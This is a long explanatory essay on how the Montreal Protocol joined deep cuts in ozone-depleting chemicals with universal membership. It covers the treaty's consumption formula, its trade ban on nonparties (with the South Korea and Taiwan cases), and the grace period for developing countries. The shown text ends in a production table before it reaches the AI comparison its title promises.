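# How the Montreal Protocol Combined Deep Cuts with Universal Membership, and Whether AI Resembles Ozone

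## The ozone problem and the terms of the 1987 treaty

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is an international treaty that limits, and in most cases has almost ended, the production of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Negotiators adopted it on 16 September 1987, it took effect on 1 January 1989, and every country has since joined. Treaties that require large changes tend to attract few members. The Protocol is the best-known exception, which is why some people who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it as a model. Whether it can serve as one depends on how it combined deep cuts with full membership, and on how closely AI resembles the problem that negotiators faced in the 1980s.

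### The chemicals and what they do to ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃). Most of it sits in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Less ozone there means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, came into use around 1930 as refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. Halons, which contain bromine, were used to put out fires in places such as aircraft and computer rooms, where water would ruin the equipment. Engineers valued both families for their stability. The main CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, but the same stability lets them survive for decades in the lower atmosphere, long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere.

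There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom converts an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and is left unchanged. It can start again at once, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction locks it into a harmless compound. Bromine works in a similar way and destroys far more ozone per atom.

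The loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, traces it to the polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into destructive ones, and when sunlight returns in spring, the ozone above the continent thins drastically. This seasonal thinning is called the ozone hole, and its size in a given year depends on the weather as well as the amount of chlorine.

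### What negotiators knew in 1985 and 1987

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Laboratory work confirmed the reactions, but for more than a decade nobody could show that CFCs had destroyed ozone in the atmosphere. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), calls the Protocol the first global environmental treaty about a problem that existed only in theory.

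In May 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their research station. By the time of the Montreal talks everyone knew about the hole, but they did not agree on its cause. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others blamed winds or solar activity. The aircraft measurements that pointed firmly to chlorine came out only after the treaty was signed, so in September 1987 a government could still doubt in good faith that human-made substances were the primary cause. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) treats this as settled.

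The cost of acting was uncertain too. American firms had done some research on substitutes, but according to DeSombre, none was ready and all looked expensive. DuPont, the largest American producer, still came to support international controls during the talks.

### From Vienna to Montreal

On 22 March 1985, before anyone outside the British Antarctic Survey had heard of the ozone hole, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its parties promise to cooperate in research, exchange information and take "appropriate" measures, which the convention does not specify. It limits no chemical, but it allows for later protocols with real obligations. DeSombre credits this two-stage form with starting formal talks when governments agreed on little about the science or the need to act. She also thinks it produced a stronger treaty, sooner, than waiting would have.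 That is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the talks that would otherwise have begun in 1988, with the cause of the hole established.

The Protocol followed thirty months later. Its original list of controlled substances (the chemicals in its annexes, to which its limits apply) was short: five CFCs and three halons. A richer party, meaning a richer state that had bound itself to the treaty, had to do the following:

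- hold its consumption of the five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989;
- bring it down to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, and to 50 per cent by 1999;
- hold its consumption of the three halons at the 1986 level by 1993, with no cut after that.

The treaty set similar but somewhat looser limits on production. Under the freeze, for instance, a producing country could exceed its 1986 output of CFCs by up to 10 per cent to supply developing countries or take over production from another party.

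The 1986 figure is the baseline for measuring a country's required cuts. Because 1986 had ended before negotiators signed, a government could not raise its allowance by having its factories produce more while countries were ratifying the treaty.

The treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. A government that ratified early therefore ran little risk of having to cut its own use while most of the large users carried on, because in that case the treaty would bind nobody.

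### How the treaty counts consumption

The Montreal Protocol defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports. The term is slightly misleading because this figure doesn't measure how much CFC people spray or how much leaks from old refrigerators.

The treaty also weights each substance's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a value of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and halon-1301 has 10, so 100 tonnes of halon-1301 count as much as 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12.

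Take two invented countries. Country A makes no CFCs and buys what it needs from Country B.

| Weighted tonnes | Country A (importer) | Country B (exporter) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0 | 4,000 t of CFC-12 and 1,000 t of CFC-113: 4,000 + 800 = 4,800 |
| Imports | 1,000 t of CFC-12 and 500 t of CFC-113: 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 | 0 |
| Exports | 0 | 1,400 |
| **Consumption** | 0 + 1,400 − 0 = **1,400** | 4,800 + 0 − 1,400 = **3,400** |

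If these are the 1986 figures, Country A has to be at 700 weighted tonnes by 1999 and Country B at 1,700. Each country may choose which CFCs to cut, because the limit covers them as a group. Country A could keep all its CFC-113 (400 weighted tonnes) and cut its CFC-12 from 1,000 tonnes to 300. It could not make up for extra CFCs by using less halon, since halons have their own limit.

The two consumption figures add up to 4,800, the total that Country B produced. Each tonne counts once, against the country where it stays. A limit on production alone would have put no obligation on Country A and left it dependent on whatever Country B chose to sell. The formula is also practical because a handful of chemical plants and the customs offices can supply the numbers, whereas no inspector could track the gas escaping from millions of appliances.

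From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to states outside the treaty when calculating its consumption. If Country A had stayed out, Country B's consumption would have risen from 3,400 to 4,800 even with no change in its production. The formula also counts only bulk chemicals, not those inside finished goods, so importing a refrigerator that contains CFC-12 adds nothing to a country's consumption under the treaty.

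### Why a treaty usually trades depth against participation

The ozone layer protects everyone, whether or not they help preserve it. That invites free riding, or benefiting from others' cuts while making none. Suppose there are ten equal countries, cutting costs a country 3 units, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 unit to all ten, itself included. If all ten cut, each comes out 7 ahead (10 − 3), but a country that stays out while the other nine cut comes out 9 ahead. Whatever the others do, each country is 2 units better off not cutting, and if all ten follow that reasoning, none gains anything.

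Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries that do not restrict it, makes this worse. If factories in the parties must give up CFCs, a company can move its refrigerator plant to a nonparty and ship the refrigerators back. The parties have then paid for a cut, but much of the chlorine still reaches the stratosphere, and the nonparty has gained an industry that gives it another reason to stay out.

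Both problems grow with a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states go beyond what they would have done without it. Depth therefore depends on the country as well as the percentage in the text. A 50 per cent cut is shallow for a country that was about to halve its use anyway. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, and DeSombre reports that American companies expected stricter domestic law to follow, so some of what the Protocol required there might have happened without it. The same cut would have been very deep for a country with no such laws and a growing demand for refrigerators.

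Deeper cuts increase what a country saves by staying out of a treaty and how much business can move to non-members. Negotiators who want more members therefore tend to soften the terms. The Vienna Convention is about as soft as a treaty can be, and the Protocol also makes concessions. A country with CFC plants under construction or contract before 16 September 1987 could add their output to its 1986 baseline if its national legislation had provided for the plants before 1987, it finished them by the end of 1990, and its consumption stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person. The clause suited the Soviet Union, which had a five-year plan, and brought in a large member in exchange for a somewhat higher ceiling.

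Concessions of that kind only move a treaty along the trade-off. The Protocol also has four devices that could ease the trade-off itself:

- The nonparty trade ban forbids parties to trade controlled substances, and some products containing them, with nonparties.
- The grace period gives a developing country with low consumption per person (originally under 0.3 kilograms a year) ten extra years before the controls bind it; such a country is an Article 5 party, after the article that sets out the rule.
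- The Multilateral Fund, which the parties added in 1990 and the richer ones pay for, meets the agreed incremental costs of Article 5 parties, meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before.
- Adjustments let the parties change the cuts for an already controlled substance by a decision that binds all of them without ratification, whereas an amendment, which can add new chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it.

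### The result so far

The Protocol now has 198 parties, including the European Union. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, Meg Seki, head of the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances were no longer in use.

The atmosphere is slower to respond, because CFCs released decades ago are still in it. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a release from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), says these substances peaked in the Antarctic stratosphere around 2000. Their levels have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. The release also gives recovery dates from the 2022 edition of the official scientific assessment, which WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. If policies stay as they are, ozone should return to its 1980 values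 by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. The next edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2026*, is due in full at the end of the year. In November 2026, NOAA still expected recovery later this century.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst, the layer over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to the Ozone and UV Bulletin of WMO (2026). A year later the hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, though NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) notes that it was not as deep as other large ones. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. A better guide to the treaty's effect is an estimate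 by Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, that the 2026 hole would have been some 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

The ozone layer could still recover later than projected. The controls exempt ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as feedstock to make other chemicals, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions are now delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s. In November 2025 the parties postponed a decision on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

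## The ban on trade with countries outside the treaty

Article 4 of the Protocol governs trade between parties and countries outside the treaty. It covers the chemicals, goods that contain them, goods made with them, and the technology for producing them. Negotiators settled some of these rules in 1987 and left the rest for the parties to work out later. The resulting ban was narrower than the one they had threatened, which matters when judging its effect on countries such as South Korea.

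### What the article forbids

The UN Environment Programme's page *Article 4* gives the 1987 wording, and the programme also publishes the article as it stands after five amendments.

| What parties must do about nonparties | 1987 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled substances | Ban them within a year of the treaty taking effect | Ban them, from a separate date for each group of chemicals |
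| Exports of controlled substances | Article 5 parties ban them from 1993 | All parties ban them, from 1993 for the original CFCs and halons |
| Imports of goods containing the chemicals | List the goods within three years, then ban them | The same, with similar duties for some later chemicals |
| Imports of goods made with the chemicals | Decide within five years whether a ban is feasible | The same, with similar duties for some later chemicals |
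| Exports of technology | "Discourage" them | Discourage them "to the fullest practicable extent" |
| New subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a nonparty produce the chemicals | Refuse them | The same, for more chemicals |

The import ban began on 1 January 1990. On its own, it had little effect on countries that bought their CFCs abroad, since they had none to export.

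The export rules mattered more to importers, but the 1987 text barred only Article 5 parties from selling to nonparties. Richer parties could still do so, though from 1993 these sales counted against their own consumption limits. Negotiators presumably gave Article 5 parties a flat ban because they had no binding limit during their grace period. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 removed the distinction and banned exports to nonparties by all parties. A nonparty then faced losing its foreign supply all at once, while parties gave up the same chemicals in stages.

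The rule on goods closed a gap, since the treaty's consumption formula leaves out chemicals inside finished products. Without it, a nonparty could have turned its CFCs into refrigerators and sold those to parties. In June 1991 the parties adopted a list of six kinds of product:

- air-conditioning units for cars and trucks;
- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps;
- aerosols, except medical ones;
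- portable fire extinguishers;
- insulating boards, panels and pipe covers;
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making plastic foam.

The list took effect on 27 May 1992, according to the British government's printed copy of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, and parties then had a year to ban imports of the listed goods. A party that objected to the list in time did not have to apply it. The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals they added in 1990 and 1992. According to the OECD, this was because the main producers had joined by then and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban on the goods could start.

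The technology clause is the weakest part of the article. A government could plausibly claim to have "discouraged" the sale of a CFC plant by advising the seller against it. The duty to refuse public money for such sales is stricter, but it covers only new support. Both rules exempt equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals or for developing substitutes.

The ban also came late for some chemicals. The parties added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less damaging substitutes for CFCs, to the treaty's controls in 1992. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision V/20*, they asked their technical panel whether a trade ban on HCFCs was feasible, and the ban did not begin until 2004.

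### Why the parties gave up on goods made with the chemicals

The remaining threat in the 1987 text was potentially the largest. In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to make a huge range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food, and most of those goods contained no CFCs when they reached the customer. In the standard example, a factory washed a circuit board in CFC-113, the solvent evaporated, and the board went into a television.

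In 1993 the parties' Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studied whether to ban imports of goods made with the controlled chemicals. It found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, at great expense, but that other goods, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, carried no traces by which customs officers could identify them. The panel weighed the cost of testing against the very small amount of CFC used to make each product and advised against a ban. The parties agreed. UNEP's *Decision V/17* calls a ban "not feasible" at "this stage" but asks the panel to review the matter at regular intervals, so a ban remained legally possible.

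The parties reached the same view about methyl bromide, a gas that farmers and shippers use to kill pests, without formally studying feasibility. Nobody could reliably show whether a sack of grain had been fumigated with it, so they banned trade with nonparties in cans and cylinders of the gas but not in treated grain.

### Who counts as an outsider

Paragraph 9 of the current article treats a state as a nonparty for each controlled substance whose controls it has not accepted. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. A country that had ratified only the Protocol was a party for CFC-12 but a nonparty for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that the London Amendment added. Staying out of that amendment could not end its trade in CFC-12, because the export ban on the original chemicals applies only to states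 outside the 1987 treaty, as UNEP's *Decision IV/17A* confirmed in 1992. A country that rejected an amendment therefore risked losing trade only in the substances that amendment added, which was a smaller penalty than the one for staying out of the Protocol itself.

The rule was awkward to apply. In 2003 the parties had to clarify which countries counted as nonparties for HCFCs, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then found that import and export rules it had issued that January did not match the clarification.

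Paragraph 8 exempts a nonparty from the ban if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show it. The nonparty must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means cutting off trade with other nonparties. The 1987 version lifted only the import bans, but the current one can also lift the export bans.

Read literally, the paragraph holds even poor nonparties to the rich countries' timetable in Article 2, because it does not mention the ten extra years that Article 5 gives developing parties. A developing country could therefore follow the slower timetable as a party or prove that it met the faster one as a nonparty.

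Few states that meant to stay out seem to have used the exemption. Colombia is the clearest case of an outsider that did. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992) lists it among the 25 nonparty states at the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992, where the parties applied the paragraph 8 exemption to it. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, from the same meeting, offered provisional relief from the export bans to any nonparty that declared its compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993.

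When the parties reviewed the replies later that year, they told the states concerned that the trade restrictions applied to all nonparties. UNEP's *Decision V/3* made an exception for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had joined the Protocol, had shown that they complied in 1992 and were still completing ratification of the London Amendment. They got another year on condition that they sent data for 1993, and UNEP's *Decision VI/4* (1994) records that Poland and Turkey did so and had complied.

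Later cases look similar. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions on Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan, and then on seven more states including Kenya and Ecuador, all about the Beijing Amendment of 1999. In practice, paragraph 8 mostly protected members whose parliaments were slow to ratify. It still mattered legally because it let the parties argue that they were penalising conduct rather than mere absence from a treaty.

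### Two aims, and a disagreement about them

The ban had two purposes: to make membership worth having, and to prevent leakage of CFC production to nonparties.

Both appear in a cable that the US State Department sent to its embassies in October 1987, under the heading *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. In it, the department argued that nearly universal membership would remove the prospect of "pollution havens". It also told diplomats in newly industrialising countries that America's trading partners could avoid the trade controls by joining. Embassies were to report any plans for new CFC plants and discourage them by pointing to the shrinking market. In Montreal, Tunisia's delegation had mentioned a plan for a plant to supply its region.

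Negotiators later disagreed about the ban's main aim. Some remembered it as maximum participation, while others thought participation was a side effect of controls meant chiefly to keep industry from moving to countries outside the treaty. The text offers some support for each view. Paragraph 8 rewards a country for behaving well without joining, which would be odd if membership were all that mattered. But cutting off a nonparty's supply of CFCs does more to make it join than to keep factories from moving there, since a country that can no longer import CFCs has, if anything, a new reason to build a plant.

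The aims of widening membership and preventing relocation also overlap, because factories cannot move to a nonparty once every country has joined. The OECD found very few documented cases of relocation and credited wide membership, to which the ban was one contributor among several. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the small number of cases cannot show how much the ban did by itself.

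The OECD also describes how the ban puts more pressure on nonparties as more countries join. Suppose a country outside the treaty sells refrigerators worth 100 million dollars a year, spread evenly over ten markets. Staying out endangers 20 million dollars of sales when two of those markets have joined, and 90 million when nine have. Such a ban is weak when there are few members, and the Protocol avoided that stage by not taking effect until states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. By 1997 the OECD counted only 24 nonparties, with a combined population of about 120 million. The effect is weaker on a country with a large home market that can make its own CFCs, which is why China and India could hold out for money.

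The OECD notes that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the London meeting of 1990, and concludes that the ban and the grace period were not enough to attract them. But in mid-1990 only the import ban was in force. The rules that would cut off a nonparty's supply and its sales of refrigerators were almost three years away, though governments could foresee them. Low membership in 1990 is therefore evidence that the threat of these rules was not enough to attract members, but weaker evidence about the effect of the rules once in force.

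### South Korea

Writers on the ban most readily cite South Korea as an example. Its delegates took part in the Montreal conference but did not sign. The country was building its own CFC industry, which supplied 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of switching to substitutes far above anything it could expect from the Multilateral Fund, so on these figures it had good reason to stay out of the treaty.

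South Korea also had an electronics industry that exported goods worth 13.5 billion dollars in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, had joined the treaty. South Korea acceded on 27 February 1992, according to UNEP, and accepted the London Amendment that December. The OECD presents it as perhaps the most important case of a country joining because of the trade provisions.

The dates, production figures and exports are on record, but Korea's motive for joining is an inference. The OECD draws on secondary studies by David O'Connor (1991) and Duncan Brack (1996), and cites no Korean government document that gives the reason. It also lists other possible reasons: public concern about ozone, the grace period, technical help, the prospect of money, and signals from multinational companies that CFCs had no future. In a case study, *Identifying Complementary Measures to Ensure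 the Maximum Realisation of Benefits*, the Korean authors Lee and Whang (2006) write that Korea had chosen to take an active part in protecting the ozone layer even before it joined, and they present accession as the result of that choice. This could be true, or it could be how a country prefers to describe a decision it made under pressure, but the two accounts are compatible in any case.

The parties had not banned trade in most of Korea's electronics, which would have been made with CFCs but not contained them. They had only promised to decide by 1994 whether they could ban such goods. Korea joined in early 1992, and in late 1993 the parties concluded that they could not. If fear for electronics exports drove Korea's decision, it was responding to the possibility of a ban that was never adopted. The threat to refrigerators and car air conditioners was real, since the parties had already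 adopted the product list when Korea joined, but those exports were separate from the trade behind the 13.5 billion dollars.

Money is the easiest to discount of the rival explanations for Korea's decision to join. Korea's consumption per person rose above the limit for Article 5 parties after it joined. When it qualified again in 1994, it agreed to the parties' request that reclassified countries not draw on the Fund. Those events came after the decision, so they don't show what Korean officials had hoped for in 1992, but the early cost estimates had already given them little reason to count on the Fund.

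Korea, itself a party to the treaty, later broke the ban by exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a richer state that had not accepted the Copenhagen Amendment. UNEP's *Decision XXII/16* finds Korea in breach, notes its commitment to stop such exports, and concludes that no further action is necessary. The commitment still allowed sales to Article 5 parties, whose own HCFC controls had not yet begun.

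### Taiwan

Taiwan made and traded CFCs, but it could not join the treaty because most governments did not recognise it as a state. The drafters had not settled whether Article 4, which bans trade with "any State not party", applied to Taiwan.

British government papers from 1993 show a disagreement over whether the ban covered Taiwan. The US State Department had favoured interpreting the ban to exclude Taiwan. The European Commission thought the ban did cover it, because the European regulation that applied the Protocol used the term "non-Parties" without the word "State". Britain had an interest in the American interpretation because Hong Kong, then a British territory, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production plants there.

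At the Copenhagen meeting, British diplomats had sought a better arrangement that would have held Taiwan to the controls and allowed trade restrictions to be lifted. According to a Foreign Office letter headed *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the attempt ended when the Taiwanese raised the matter in a public statement, which made Chinese agreement impossible. The parties could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority. Sue Hogwood of the Foreign Office (1993) explained in *Montreal Protocol*, a minute of 12 January, that they would not do so because nobody wanted to risk losing China's membership, which her colleagues in the environment department called "the jewel in the crown".

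The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) sets out the two remaining options. Either Taiwan was not a state and trade could continue, or it was a nonparty and trade had to stop. The department preferred the first, arguing that a ban might hurt British business without necessarily helping the ozone layer.

In *Montreal Protocol* (1993), Jill Barrett, a Foreign Office legal adviser, thought this reading was legitimate but "a rather literal one" that did not fully match the treaty's environmental purpose. She also saw that under the alternative, the ban might never end for Taiwan unless the parties devised a solution, because Taiwan, unlike other outsiders, could not join the treaty. By February the Foreign Office had settled on the literal reading. Hogwood conceded that this removed leverage over Taiwan, since Britain could tell it to comply but had little means of forcing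 it to.

Britain then lobbied for a change in European law. A draft regulation in June 1993 replaced "non-Parties" with "any State not party" in most of the relevant articles, and Barrett proposed further corrections. The final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994), defines the term "State not Party to the Protocol", which is the kind of wording Britain wanted, though this does not prove that British lobbying produced it.

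Taiwan has since adopted the controls anyway. It bans imports under a domestic regulation named after the Protocol, as it told the World Trade Organization (WTO) in *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020). It has also issued limits on HFCs, the newest controlled group, in line with the treaty's rules, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's notice *Taiwan adopts new regulations on HFCs to comply with the Kigali Amendment*.

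### The ban and trade law

The legal objection to Article 4 comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty whose rules the WTO took over in 1995. Take three GATT members, of which A and C are parties to the Protocol and B is not. A buys CFC-12 from C and refuses it from B, although the chemical is identical. B could complain on three grounds:

- Article I requires A to give B's product any advantage that it gives to the like product of another country.
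- Article XI forbids import and export bans, as opposed to duties and taxes.
- Article XIII requires any restriction on quantity to treat like products from all countries in the same way.

The defence is Article XX, which lists exceptions. Paragraph (b) allows measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) allows measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. Under either paragraph, a government may not use the measure to discriminate without good reason between countries "where the same conditions prevail", or to disguise protection of its own industry.

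Paragraph (g) looks easier to satisfy, because the ozone layer can plausibly count as an exhaustible resource and parties were cutting their own use. Under paragraph (b), earlier panels had refused to call a trade measure necessary if a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available, and a complainant might have cited the Multilateral Fund as such an alternative. However, none of those panels had judged a measure taken under an environmental treaty, and the OECD suggests that a panel might presume that the measures in a widely supported treaty were necessary.

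The test of discrimination depends on what counts as a "condition". Ian Fletcher, the British trade official who dealt with the Taiwan question, argued in February 1993 that a government's policy on CFCs was one. On that view, countries that control CFCs and countries that do not are in different conditions, so parties may treat them differently. He also drew a conclusion that was uncomfortable for his own side. If parties restricted trade with other GATT members over their CFC policies, then GATT, though not the Protocol, would require them to do the same to Taiwan once it joined GATT, if its policy fell equally short.

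Paragraph 8 of Article 4 helps the defence because it opens trade to nonparties that comply. The treatment of developing countries weakens the defence. An Article 5 party could increase its CFC use during the grace period and keep trading, while a nonparty with the same income and CFC use could not. A defender would have to argue that the party's promise of later cuts made the two countries' conditions different. That seems reasonable, but the OECD records no case in which a panel has ruled on it.

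The ban on goods made with CFCs would have been the hardest part to defend legally, since it would have treated physically identical circuit boards differently depending on whether factories had washed them with CFCs. The parties dropped the ban because of the cost of detecting such goods, so the legal question no longer arose.

American officials expected objections from the start. In a 1987 cable, the State Department assured embassies that the Protocol was consistent with GATT and promised a paper from the US trade representative for use with doubtful governments. Yet the OECD found that up to 1997 there had been no formal dispute over the ban under GATT or at the WTO. It thought few governments would want to challenge a treaty with such wide support, and the number of possible complainants kept falling. A complete outsider could not have used the Protocol's own dispute procedure, which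 serves only parties.

No case has tested the ban's legality, but governments state their defence in public. Hong Kong cites paragraph (b) for its ban on trade with nonparties, in the WTO database entry *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.6)*, and South Korea cites paragraph (g) for its restrictions under the Protocol, in *Corea, República de #9071 (v.1)*.

A dispute then became very unlikely as the remaining countries joined. Every country had ratified the Protocol by 2009 and its first four amendments by 2014. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that the nonparty rules became significant again with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the treaty, along with a delayed ban on trading them with nonparties.

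## The ten-year grace period for developing countries

A developing country that joined the treaty could keep making and buying CFCs, and increase its use of them, until mid-1999. As DeSombre explains, rich countries had relied on these cheap, safe chemicals while they industrialised, and poorer countries expected to do the same. The delay made joining less burdensome. But it also rewarded countries for raising their output in the years that would set their later limits, and left CFCs legal in some countries after they had become scarce and expensive in others.

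### Who qualified

To qualify for the grace period under Article 5, a party must be a developing country, a term the treaty does not define. Its consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, must also be below 0.3 kilograms per person when the treaty takes effect for it or at some later point before 1999. For comparison, the United States used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person in 1986.

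The second test is based on chemical use, not income. UNEP's data for 1997 list Kuwait and Qatar as Article 5 parties. They list Uzbekistan and most other former Soviet states as non-Article 5 parties, although Uzbekistan was far below the limit even in 1986.

In 1994 the parties decided that a country could lose its Article 5 status if it failed to report its baseline data within a year after the Multilateral Fund approved its national programme. Some countries were still slow to report. A later UNEP report lists twelve, including Angola, Haiti and Somalia, that held the status only temporarily.

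The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person also applied during the delay, but it was very loose for most countries. China had about 1.24 billion people in 1997, so it could have used some 373,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and halons a year, more than four times what it reported. South Korea, at 0.29 kilograms per person, was almost at the limit.

### The timetable

The delay originally applied to fairly modest duties. Under the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an Article 5 party would have had until July 2008 to halve its CFC use, and could then have carried on at half its baseline for good. At London in 1990 the parties adopted a new schedule that ended in zero. The current text, published as *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), gives Article 5 parties ten years beyond the London dates, and UNEP's *Annex A* sets out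 the result for CFCs:

| | Richer parties | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First cut | 75 per cent, January 1994 | 50 per cent, January 2005 |
| Second cut | None | 85 per cent, January 2007 |
| End of production and consumption | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Although the two freezes are ten years apart, the gap between the end dates is fourteen years. After London the parties brought the richer countries' final date forward from 2000 to 1996, while the Article 5 delay continued to run from the London schedule. For halons the gap was sixteen years. Richer parties had to stop in 1994, whereas Article 5 parties had a freeze in 2002, a 50 per cent cut in 2005 and a full phase-out in 2010, according to the halon page of UNEP's *Annex A*.

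Many Article 5 parties had no CFC plants, so the treaty let producers in richer countries keep supplying them after 1996. Each producing country could make up to its average annual output for this purpose in 1995–97. The limit fell to 80 per cent of that average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

The grace period differed from an exemption because it had a fixed end, after which Article 5 parties had the same obligation as everyone else. A CFC plant that opened in a developing country in 1995 could legally produce CFCs for at most fifteen years, with limits tightening towards the end, and its owners could know this when they built it. Under an exemption, the plant could have run for as long as it made money, and chemical companies would have had a lasting reason to move production to developing countries.

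The end date was a little less strict than the table suggests. A developing country that thought the promised money and technology inadequate could notify the Secretariat that it was unable to comply. The treaty's non-compliance procedure would then pause until the parties had met and decided what to do.

### Why a future baseline rewards higher output

Richer parties could not raise their 1986 baseline after signing, but Article 5 parties measured their cuts from 1995 to 1997, which gave them time to raise theirs. Suppose a country makes and uses one extra tonne of CFC in each of those three years. Its baseline rises by one tonne, and so does its limit under the freeze. Over the whole timetable it may then use the following extra amounts:

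- July 1999 to the end of 2004: 5.5 years × 1 tonne = 5.5 tonnes;
- 2005 and 2006: 2 years × 0.5 tonnes = 1 tonne;
- 2007 to 2009: 3 years × 0.15 tonnes = 0.45 tonnes.

The total is 6.95 tonnes, so three extra tonnes in the baseline years entitle a country to about seven more later. One extra tonne in just one of those years raises the average by a third of a tonne and entitles the country to about 2.3 more tonnes later. This assumes that the country has a use for the additional CFCs and stays under the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, which also caps the baseline.

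According to DeSombre, countries had a further incentive to build capacity because they expected the Multilateral Fund to pay for converting it, at least until the Fund ruled out funding for plants built after August 1995.

Using 1986 as the baseline for every country would have removed the incentive to inflate it, but few developing countries would have accepted this. Indonesia, for instance, consumed about 350 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and had 203 million people by 1997, so a freeze at the 1986 level would have left it with less than two grams per person. A flat allowance per person would have been harder to manipulate, but if negotiators had set it at 0.3 kilograms, China and India together could have used over 660,000 tonnes a year.

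### What happened to production

Output in developing countries did grow, in some cases enormously. UNEP's data compare 1986 with 1997, the last of the baseline years:

| Weighted tonnes | 1986 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC production, all Article 5 parties | 56,068 | 110,080 | +96% |
| CFC consumption, all Article 5 parties | 131,023 | 139,908 | +7% |
| CFC production, China | 11,540 | 50,324 | +336% |
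| CFC production, India | 2,202 | 23,658 | +974% |
| Halon production, China | 11,200 | 45,196 | +304% |

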